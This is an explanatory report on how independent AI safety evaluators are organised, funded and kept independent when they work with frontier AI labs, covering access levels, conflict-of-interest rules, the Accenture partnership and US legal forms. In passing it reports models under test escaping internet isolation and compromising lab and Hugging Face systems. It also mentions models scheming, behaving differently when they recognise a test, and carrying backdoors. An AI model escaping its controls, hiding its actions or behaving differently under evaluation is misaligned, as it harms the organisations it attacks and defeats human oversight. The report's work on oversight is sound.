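# Legal structure and governance of independent AI safety organisations that work with AI labs

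## What outside organisations ask of labs, and what labs need in return

In AI safety, a lab is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are labs. An outside organisation is one that studies the safety of these models and that no lab owns or controls. It acts as an evaluator when it tests a lab's models or reviews the lab's safety claims and practices, and as an embedded evaluator when its staff work inside the lab for a period, with access to internal systems and people. Four outside organisations come up repeatedly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and how far they can speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers' intentions. SecureBio is a biosecurity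 nonprofit, and Transluce builds methods and tools for analysing how AI agents behave.

These organisations depend on labs because most of the evidence they want is non-public information, meaning models, documents, data or conversations that a lab shares under a duty of confidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators and has them report evidence and conclusions. The public has to rely on the evaluator's account of the material, which is worth little unless the evaluator is independent, that is, free from ties of money, control or career that would give it a reason to favour the lab.

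### How the arrangement began

In the first half of 2023 METR, then a team called ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of their own), and they never had the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and so might have done better on the same tests. Confidentiality agreements covered all the work. METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. When some people took METR for the labs' auditor, it replied that it had audited neither model and that it regarded the work as informal pilots and research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

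By 2024 critics were complaining that labs barely used external evaluators. METR's list of its risk assessments fits the complaint, with no entries between GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024. People at METR thought that labs' reluctance to share limited their work more than METR's own capacity did. Some lab staff reportedly thought that outsiders worked slowly and got less out of a model than the lab's own people could. METR's list has since grown to 22 entries, the latest being Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and METR marks all but three as partnerships with a company.

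### Kinds of collaboration

The oldest arrangement is testing a model before release. The lab gives an outside evaluator access to an unreleased version, and the evaluator runs its own tasks and writes up the result. METR published a summary of one such test, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June 2026.

Outside organisations have come to regard this as insufficient. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before release. Safety also depends heavily on the procedures around the model, such as whether the lab's monitoring covers every internal use, and testing the model alone cannot establish that. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test (evaluation awareness), so good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence than it seems.

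Evaluators therefore also check the reasoning in labs' risk reports, in which labs argue from their own evidence about how dangerous their models are. In May 2026, METR published its review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers worked from a version that included five passages omitted from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR has also widened its assessments from models to companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use in-house.

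Investigating an incident requires more from a lab, because something has already gone wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports their findings. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and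 how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. That is a lot of access by 2023 standards, but less than METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR had asked a month earlier to run every model involved, interview staff and scan training data for similar behaviour. In August it could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use the model either. The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts because METR had noted gaps in a draft.

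In joint research, the lab is a partner as well as a subject. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a stress test of OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents that research as groundwork for the deepest kind of collaboration, in which outside researchers work inside the lab. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations the next month.

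### Levels of access

Until recently, evaluators and labs had no common way of describing the very different things that "access" covers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

The lowest level of model access is the public interface, which an evaluator can use only after release. The product's safety filters may hide what the model can do, query limits may leave too little data for statistics, and the public is already exposed to any danger the evaluator finds. With black-box access before release, the evaluator can send queries and read outputs but cannot see the model's inner workings. This access is much more useful if it includes the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) or the answers of a "helpful-only"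 version that has not been trained to refuse. A chain of thought helps an evaluator tell whether a model cannot do a task or is declining to do it.

Grey-box access gives an evaluator partial access to a model's internals. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. It can use these to estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is, whereas black-box testers have to sample repeatedly. It may also fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. White-box access adds full use of activations and gradients, the signals that pass through the model when it runs and when it is trained. Researchers can search these for signs of a hidden behaviour that never shows up in the outputs. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a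 closed model.

Labs can also disclose a little or nearly everything about each of their training data, deployed set-up, internal test results and safety measures. For internal tests, the least a lab can give is a yes-or-no attestation, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's. A lab can disclose more by describing its methods and sample sizes, and the most by sharing the full reports and transcripts.

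Time is where practice has fallen furthest behind. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, whereas external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In one to three weeks, Charnock and colleagues argue, evaluators can often find only the obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. They combine the three aspects into access levels:

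| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including chain of thought and helpful-only versions | Minimal, with more detail on safety measures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
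| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to safety filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that hinge on the result |

A one-week test does not meet even AL1, however deep the access. A lab cannot simply make up for a lack of one aspect with more of another. For example, black-box queries may not reveal a backdoor planted in a model, even if the evaluator has the entire training set. The levels are based on public information about past evaluations and have no separate category for conversations with staff, which embedded evaluators now seek. OpenAI's description of its November pilots, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes model checkpoints, source code and discussions with the engineers responsible.

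### What labs fear

Each increase in access gives a lab more to lose. An evaluator who stress-tests safety filters ends up with a list of ways around them, which would help an attacker if it leaked. A skilled person may be able to infer a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone, and an organisation that works with several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. White-box access adds the risk that someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that labs can contain most of these risks, for instance by letting evaluators work through an interface so that the weights never leave the lab's servers. Their confidence rests largely on safeguards in other industries, and they concede that some of the privacy-preserving tools are still too slow and cumbersome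 for reliable use at scale.

Lost staff time and delayed releases are more mundane problems than a leak, but they are certain to arise. Lab staff have to set up accounts, supervise visitors and answer questions. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own side. A 20-day evaluation can hold up a launch, and if the lab keeps improving the model in the meantime, the evaluator may have tested a different version from the one customers get.

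Even an accurate and secure evaluation can expose a lab to bad publicity and legal risk. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Whatever evidence the state relied on, a lab's lawyers will know that a published account of an incident may help a plaintiff. Encryption and locked rooms don't reduce that risk. A lab that worries about it will want a say over the scope of an evaluation and what is published, and on those questions its interests differ from the public's.

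### What labs require

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, is the fullest source for the labs' own account of their conditions. The Forum is an industry body whose members are frontier AI companies, and it sees three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the lab's own tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. They can also test a model with their own methods, or provide expertise that the lab lacks, for example in biosecurity.

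In return, the Forum's members look for rigorous methods, expertise in the risk at issue and "security readiness", by which they mean strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and controls on who can open what. An assessor must show that it can handle privileged access before it receives any, which is awkward for a young organisation because it must spend money on security before it has a lab to work with. Even after that, the assessor should get only the minimum information necessary, with training data and model weights protected.

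The Forum describes current practice and claims no authority to set standards. It leaves the depth and timing of assessments to the developer, and accepts that sufficiently independent teams inside a lab may do some of the open-ended testing. Its list of good qualities includes independence of judgement but not a right to publish.

Fourteen months later, Anthropic described its needs differently. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company wants evaluators to have expertise, financial and operational independence, freedom to publish, and access that extends to how it trained its models and how its safeguards work. This is one lab's position, taken after a summer of incidents and under political pressure, and it does not replace the older conditions. The headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* still include a secure on-site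 environment and a procedure for disputes, alongside conflict disclosures.

### Two tests of credibility

An outside organisation therefore needs the lab to trust it with secrets and people outside the lab to believe its findings. Nearly every choice about its legal form, board, funding, security and contracts affects at least one of these.

The close relationships that help an outside organisation gain access to a lab can make it harder to remain independent. In August METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that a wish not to deter labs from inviting investigators had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) treats such closeness as disqualifying. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong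 social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which hosts some lab staff. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. None of this makes a particular METR finding wrong, but readers cannot inspect the confidential evidence, so the ties are among the few things they can use to judge METR's findings.

OpenAI's rules for staff contact in its November pilot with Apollo Research help protect confidential information, but they may also discourage employees from raising safety concerns. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance the employees with whom Apollo may speak. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. This is sensible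 for the lab because fewer people can disclose something by accident, and OpenAI knows who they are. But an employee with a safety concern presumably knows that OpenAI can identify them, and may keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that staff are the people who tell an evaluator what it is missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to others. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers can at least consider the restriction when they weigh its findings.

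## Independence and conflicts of interest

When Apollo Research publishes the limits of its access at OpenAI, readers learn what its team could examine, but they also need to know whether anyone on the team had a reason to favour OpenAI. A conflict of interest is a particular tie, such as owning shares in the lab under review, that could bias an evaluator's judgement or appear to. Appearances matter because the evidence is confidential and readers have little else to go on. When one person has a conflict, the usual remedy is recusal, which means keeping that person out of the affected work.

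Anthropic lists expertise and independence as separate criteria for evaluators, and an organisation can meet either one without the other. A retired judge with no ties to any lab would be independent, but would probably not notice when a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

An organisation can take a position on AI policy and still be independent. METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of advanced AI systems, and that it wants to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes. That outlook may make its staff quicker to see danger, which a sceptical reader can allow for, but it gives them no reason to favour Anthropic or OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence. This would exclude auditors who take instructions from a political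 party, but presumably not those who only hold political opinions.

An independent evaluator can be on good terms with a lab's staff and still publish a damning report on the lab. Hostility does not guarantee independence, since a critic may own shares in the lab's competitor.

### Money, control, careers and choice

Money is the most obvious tie between safety organisations and labs. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction, which rules out gifts they route through a charitable fund. METR does accept free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are the labs' main product and that METR receives millions of dollars' worth. This objection is weak when METR uses the tokens to test the donor's own model, since they are a cost of the evaluation. It is stronger when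 METR uses them for its general research and engineering, because they then save it money much as a donation would.

Money from a lab's shares can also reach an evaluator indirectly. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares given away by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund the philanthropies that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without verifying it. It cites a Forbes estimate that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, one of the philanthropies in Bass's account, wrote that his organisation had not received the shares. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a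 RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, but concedes he cannot prove the money was meant for METR.

Moskovitz's reply addresses personal gain but not the grantees, who may benefit if a foundation's shares rise and it has more to give away. But this incentive is indirect and much weaker than owning the shares would be. It would bias a report only if METR's staff expected that criticising Anthropic would lose them a grant.

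A lab can control an evaluator by owning it, appointing its board, or supplying things it cannot work without. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* summarises Anthropic's independence criterion as owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Embedding makes some operational dependence unavoidable, because METR's embedded staff work on Anthropic's own systems. Gyges expects them to be well aware that Anthropic can remove them. If it did, METR would lose one assessment but could continue its other research. Losing free tokens from several labs at once would probably harm METR more.

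Evaluators' staff may have conflicts of interest because of past jobs at AI labs or the prospect of future ones. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that her colleagues include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Former employees may have friends at the lab, still own shares in it, or want to defend the work they did there. The prospect of a future job may matter more, since labs are among the few employers looking for an evaluator's particular skills.

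An evaluator with none of these ties still depends on the lab to choose it. Experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An evaluator that wants to be hired again may hold back criticism. Even if every evaluator is honest, their methods can differ, and a lab that picks the one whose methods tend to find the fewest problems gives the public a more favourable picture than the whole group would have given. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

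### Why ties reduce credibility

The argument against ties has three premises: a tie gives an evaluator something to gain or lose from what it reports, such incentives shift judgement even in people who mean to be honest, and readers cannot see the shift. If all three are true, readers should put less weight on findings from an evaluator with ties, even though the findings may be correct.

Some ties to a lab create no incentive to favour it. A researcher who resigned over a lab's safety record and sold their shares has little reason to flatter it, but may bear a grudge, which is a conflict of interest the lab could fairly object to. Evaluators also have a strong incentive to be accurate, because their reports are useful only if people believe them. This is a real protection, but a bad report damages an evaluator's reputation only if someone discovers the error, and confidentiality makes discovery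 slow and uncertain.

Whether an incentive shifts judgement depends partly on how much judgement the work requires. If an evaluator fixes its tests and thresholds in advance, friendly and hostile analysts should reach much the same score. Investigating an incident requires far more judgement. In the Hugging Face case, METR's team had to interpret the agents' reasoning, settle the report's wording and decide which redactions to accept. METR admitted that wanting to keep labs willing to cooperate had affected some of those decisions. This admission supports the premise that incentives can shift judgement, and it is more persuasive because it comes from the evaluator itself.

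An evaluator can help readers judge its report by disclosing its ties and the conditions of its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR disclosed that its agreement to assess Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, and that Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A reader who knows this can be more careful, but still can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, if any. Some readers will ignore a disclosure, and others will use it to dismiss a sound report. Readers get better evidence when a second evaluator with different ties repeats the work.

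One could also accept all three premises but object that acting on them would exclude people with needed expertise. Few people understand how labs train and test frontier models, and many of those who do learned it at a lab. If evaluators turned them all away, labs would face reviewers who were easier to mislead, and the public would be no better off. This is a good reason to hire former lab staff, but not to let them keep shares in the lab or discuss a job there during a review, since their expertise depends on neither. Where one organisation lacks the necessary knowledge, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or a consortium. Former lab staff could then advise on technical questions while people without ties to the lab wrote the conclusions.

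### Published conflict rules

METR's website summary of its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessment reports. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives four rules from a longer internal policy. Three concern money or people, and the fourth rules out work that would misrepresent Apollo's research or results.

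| Subject | METR's public summary | Apollo Research's four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the lab | Mitigate the conflict where possible, otherwise disclose it | Recuse anyone with a financial interest from that evaluation |
| Grants and gifts | No funding from AI companies, and no donations by frontier lab employees or at their direction | No miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate |
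| Fees | None from AI companies, though METR accepts free tokens | Allowed at fair market value, but never contingent on the outcome |
| Former jobs, relatives and job-seeking | The general commitment to mitigate or disclose | No specific rule |
| Telling readers | Disclose unmitigated conflicts in the report | No specific rule |

METR and Apollo have different rules about what funding they accept. Apollo requests fees from the parties it works for, and METR would refuse such fees. Apollo's ban on miscellaneous grants, read strictly, could rule out the free tokens that METR uses for general engineering. An organisation that adopted both sets of rules would need donors to cover all its costs, including computing.

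Apollo's rule on shares is firmer than METR's because recusal is automatic once Apollo considers that someone has a financial interest. METR's summary would allow a shareholder to stay on the team if METR could not mitigate the conflict and disclosed it. Anthropic's criterion is stricter than either, since evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. If that applies only to the organisation and not to each member of the team, a nonprofit that owns no shares could still employ people who do.

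Apollo's recusal rule covers only financial interests, so it does not apply to a close friendship with the head of the team under review. METR's wording is more general and can cover the social ties it has disclosed. Gyges prefers the accountants' standard, under which having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict. Applying that standard to every friendship would exclude a large part of a small field. A narrower rule could cover households by counting a partner's shares as the evaluator's own and recusing anyone whose partner or close relative works on the systems under review.

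Past employment cannot be undone, so the conflicts it creates require a time limit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction, during which they stay out of certain work. Neither METR's summary nor Apollo's four rules include such a period, so nothing in those texts would prevent a researcher from joining a review of a lab they left a month earlier.

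### Shares and job offers

A researcher who has left a lab but still owns $1 million of its shares would lose $20,000 if a critical report lowered the lab's value by 2%. Few people would falsify a result over that, but it might affect how hard they argued for a disputed paragraph. Selling the shares is the cleanest solution, but shareholders in a private company often have to wait for a sale that the company organises. Until then, the researcher can be recused from work on that lab. Promising the shares to charity is a weaker remedy, because the researcher may still want the price to rise for the charity's sake.

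If the shareholder runs the organisation, recusing them from one evaluation is not enough, because they still decide the pay and promotion of the people working on it. Gyges makes this point about accounting firms, where the managers' ties matter as well as the auditors'. A board member or an outside adviser would have to take over those decisions for the project team, which is awkward for an organisation of METR's size.

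Apollo's recusal rule covers only interests in the organisation under evaluation. A researcher who owned OpenAI shares could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic and would still be allowed to write it. METR's rule on donations is wider and applies to employees of every frontier AI company. A recusal rule could likewise cover shares in all of these companies.

A researcher who is interviewing at the lab under review may soften a finding to please a future manager, even though no money has changed hands. Apollo's rule might not apply until the researcher has an offer that includes pay or shares, and METR can mitigate the conflict only if somebody tells it about the interviews. Embedding evaluators in the lab increases the risk because they work every day beside people who could recruit them.

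A workable rule would apply from the first serious conversation about a job, whoever started it. The researcher would tell one designated person in confidence, since many researchers would keep quiet if they had to tell the whole team they were thinking of leaving. The researcher would then immediately recuse themselves, and a colleague would recheck any important judgement the researcher had made since the conversation.

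An evaluator may have a conflict of interest if the lab it evaluates might buy it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is one of the four evaluators that OpenAI named in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's owners do not make decisions with a sale to OpenAI in mind. But OpenAI also describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but this gives the public less reason to treat it as an independent check.

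### Accenture's two roles

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. The companies already had a large commercial partnership. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude models, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

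An open letter published the same day, signed by more than 100 AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, set out conditions that this partnership does not appear to meet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum standard for independence. Under that standard, an embedded evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have "other significant commercial business with them", or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

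Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic owns or governs Accenture. The joint business group, however, looks like the kind of other business that the signatories meant, as Tom's Guide also observed. The condition on rewards is harder to apply. Anthropic funds the evaluation directly, and there is no report of a bonus for favourable results. But Accenture has built a practice around Claude and could lose sales if it found Claude unsafe, so it has a financial stake in the findings even if its fee is fixed.

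Anthropic's reasons for choosing Accenture mostly concern expertise and capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI in many industries, and that this experience informs its approach to safety. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic also concedes that no settled system exists for funding such work. It told reporters that it was paying Accenture because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

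Small nonprofits can evaluate only a fraction of what Anthropic does because they have far fewer staff. Gyges, who opposes relying on METR, puts METR's staff at about 35 and Anthropic's in the thousands. Experience with business customers also helps evaluators test safeguards in realistic conditions. Accenture gains some of that experience by selling services based on the models it will evaluate, so its expertise is hard to separate from its conflict of interest.

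Anthropic's best answer to the letter is that Accenture will not be the only evaluator. The deal is non-exclusive, Anthropic expects labs to use several evaluators at once, and Accenture will work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This helps if evaluators without commercial ties examine the same questions. If Anthropic divides the work so that only Accenture tests a particular safeguard, nobody else will be able to notice a lenient result.

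Accenture could also separate its evaluators from the joint business. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team works apart from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. A similar barrier at Accenture would keep the evaluators out of sales work, and the firm could set their pay and promotion regardless of how much Claude business it wins. Publishing the value of all dealings between the companies would let outsiders judge how significant the other business is. Even with these measures, Accenture's senior management would still have an interest in the partnership as a whole.

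### Rules for company auditors

Even if a firm as large as Accenture can afford to lose Anthropic's business, the people who do the work may depend on it. Before it collapsed, the energy company Enron reported paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing its accounts for 2000 and $27 million for other work. Those fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the Houston office that ran the audit.

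The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and other companies. The Act prohibits an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company while auditing it, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and taking over internal audit work. Tax services remain legal if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is a different sort of tie, since Accenture sells with Anthropic as well as to it. Separate US securities rules bar auditors from most direct business relationships of that kind with the companies they audit.

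The Act also imposes a one-year cooling-off period. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer, the audit firm generally cannot audit that company until a year after that person worked on the audit. The restriction applies to the firm, so the individual can still take the job. It covers only moves from auditor to client, whereas Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for AI auditors moving in either direction.

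Copying this rule directly could backfire. Capable evaluators are scarce, and a lab could exclude a critical one for a year by hiring a member of its team. A lab could instead promise not to recruit from an embedded team until some months after the team reports, although lawyers would need to check that the promise complies with competition and employment law.

Research provides only weak support for banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant association between fees for such services and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling company might fail. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent association between companies later having to correct their accounts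 and the fees they paid their auditors for designing financial systems or for internal audit work, both of which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services tended to have fewer corrections, although there was some association between higher fees for unspecified other services and more corrections.

Both studies use data from before the Act, so they can test the reasoning behind the ban but not its effect. That effect is hard to isolate because Congress introduced inspections of audit firms and new duties for executives at the same time. For AI evaluators, the case for banning side business therefore rests more on appearances than on proof that it corrupts results. Appearances matter more here than in accounting, where a company's later failure often exposes a bad audit.

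The Act's rule on who chooses the auditor may be the most useful part to copy. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, so executives do not pick who reviews their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board also inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. Creating that body would require government action, but a lab could let independent directors choose its evaluator now.

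## The legal forms and what each allows

A recusal rule or a committee of independent directors works only if a legal body adopts it and someone can enforce it. An organisation's legal form largely determines who can do this. It also determines whether anyone can take profits out, what kinds of money the organisation can raise, and which legal entity enters into a contract with a lab. Most of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI chose in late 2026 are American, so the most relevant laws are US tax law and the company law of Delaware, where many US companies incorporate.

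| Form | Who controls it | Who may receive profits | Who can enforce the mission | How it raises money | Who signs and is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor's board, though project leaders usually run the work | Nobody | The same authorities as for the sponsor | Gifts and grants to the sponsor | Usually the sponsor |
| 501(c)(3) organisation | Its board | Nobody | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the state attorney general | Gifts, grants, some fees | The organisation |
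| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Directors whom shareholders elect | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Investment, loans, fees | The company |
| Ordinary company | Directors whom shareholders elect | Shareholders | Nobody, unless its charter or a contract adds a mission | Investment, loans, fees | The company |
| University unit | The university's governing board | Nobody, though inventors may share royalties | The authorities that oversee the university | Grants, research contracts, gifts | The university |
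| UK charity | Its trustees | Nobody | The charity regulator and the courts | Gifts with tax relief, grants, some fees | The charity, or its trustees if it is unincorporated |
| UK company limited by guarantee | Its members and directors | Depends on its articles | Its members | Grants, fees, loans | The company |
| UK community interest company | Its members and directors | Shareholders, if it has any, up to a cap | A dedicated regulator and its members | Grants, fees, loans, some investment | The company |

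If an incorporated organisation breaks a contract with a lab, the lab can normally sue only the organisation, not its directors or staff. This protection doesn't cover promises people make in their own names. A researcher who signs a personal confidentiality undertaking before moving into a lab's offices can be liable for breaking it, whatever legal form their employer has.

### Projects under a fiscal sponsor

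A new evaluator can often start fastest under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that takes in the project's money. Usually the project is not a separate legal entity, so the sponsor employs the staff, owns what they produce and is liable for the project's debts. In a looser arrangement, the project is its own corporation and signs its own contracts, and the sponsor only makes grants to it.

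Apollo Research started under the sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. On its donation page, Apollo asked supporters to give to Rethink Priorities and send an email earmarking the money. Rethink Priorities would then assign all of it to Apollo. Donors in the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada could claim tax relief through existing charities, so Apollo did not have to register in each country first. US donors can deduct such gifts because the sponsor is the legal recipient and keeps final control over the money. The deduction would be at risk if the sponsor forwarded the money without supervision.

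The same arrangement makes the sponsor the lab's counterparty. An officer of the sponsor signs the confidentiality agreement, because the project's director has no authority to sign unless the sponsor delegates it. The lab then has to consider the sponsor's systems and staff as well as the researchers. If the sponsor manages the project's email and laptops, its IT administrators may be able to open the lab's documents. The sponsor's lawyers will read the agreement, and its finance staff may process invoices that reveal that an unreleased model exists. The lab must either vet these people or have the project keep its material on systems they cannot open.

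Liability can spread between unrelated projects. If a researcher on the AI project leaks a lab's secrets, the lab's claim is against the sponsor, which may also hold money for work on, say, animal welfare. A cautious sponsor may therefore want to negotiate the contract itself, which takes time, or may refuse to sign. Conflicts of interest can spread too. A sponsor that accepts a lab's donation for another project has a financial tie to that lab, even if none of the money goes to the evaluator.

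A sponsored project can settle much of this before it approaches a lab. It needs to establish in writing who may sign, which of the sponsor's staff can see confidential material and whether the sponsor takes money from labs. It also needs a plan for leaving, because the sponsor usually owns the contracts and intellectual property. The lab would have to consent to a transfer of the agreement or sign a new one. Apollo Research (2026) reported that when Apollo left its sponsor and became a PBC, the new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside firm's valuation.

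### What a 501(c)(3) organisation may do

A 501(c)(3) organisation is a US nonprofit that is exempt from income tax because its purposes are charitable, scientific or similar. It can sign contracts, own its research and employ its own staff. METR, for instance, is its own corporation.

A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody can sell it to a lab and keep the proceeds, but few people can challenge its board either. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that nonprofit boards typically choose their own successors and face neither shareholder votes nor shareholder lawsuits. The IRS can revoke the tax exemption, and a state attorney general can sue over the misuse of charitable assets. These powers concern money and purpose, so neither authority would be likely to act if an evaluator wrote a lazy report on a lab.

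Under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, no part of the organisation's net earnings may go to the benefit of "any private shareholder or individual". The Treasury regulations apply this ban on private inurement to people with a personal and private interest in the organisation's activities, in practice insiders such as founders and directors. They can draw a reasonable salary, but they cannot divide up a surplus or buy the organisation's software at a discount. The ban applies to any amount, however small. Under a separate provision, an insider who receives too much must return the excess and pay a tax of 25% of it, which rises to 200% if the insider fails to repay in time.

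The limit on private benefit is broader because it also covers benefits to outsiders, including labs. Treasury regulations require an exempt organisation to serve a public interest and not a private one. Some private benefit is unavoidable, and the law allows it if it is incidental, meaning a by-product of the public benefit and small by comparison.

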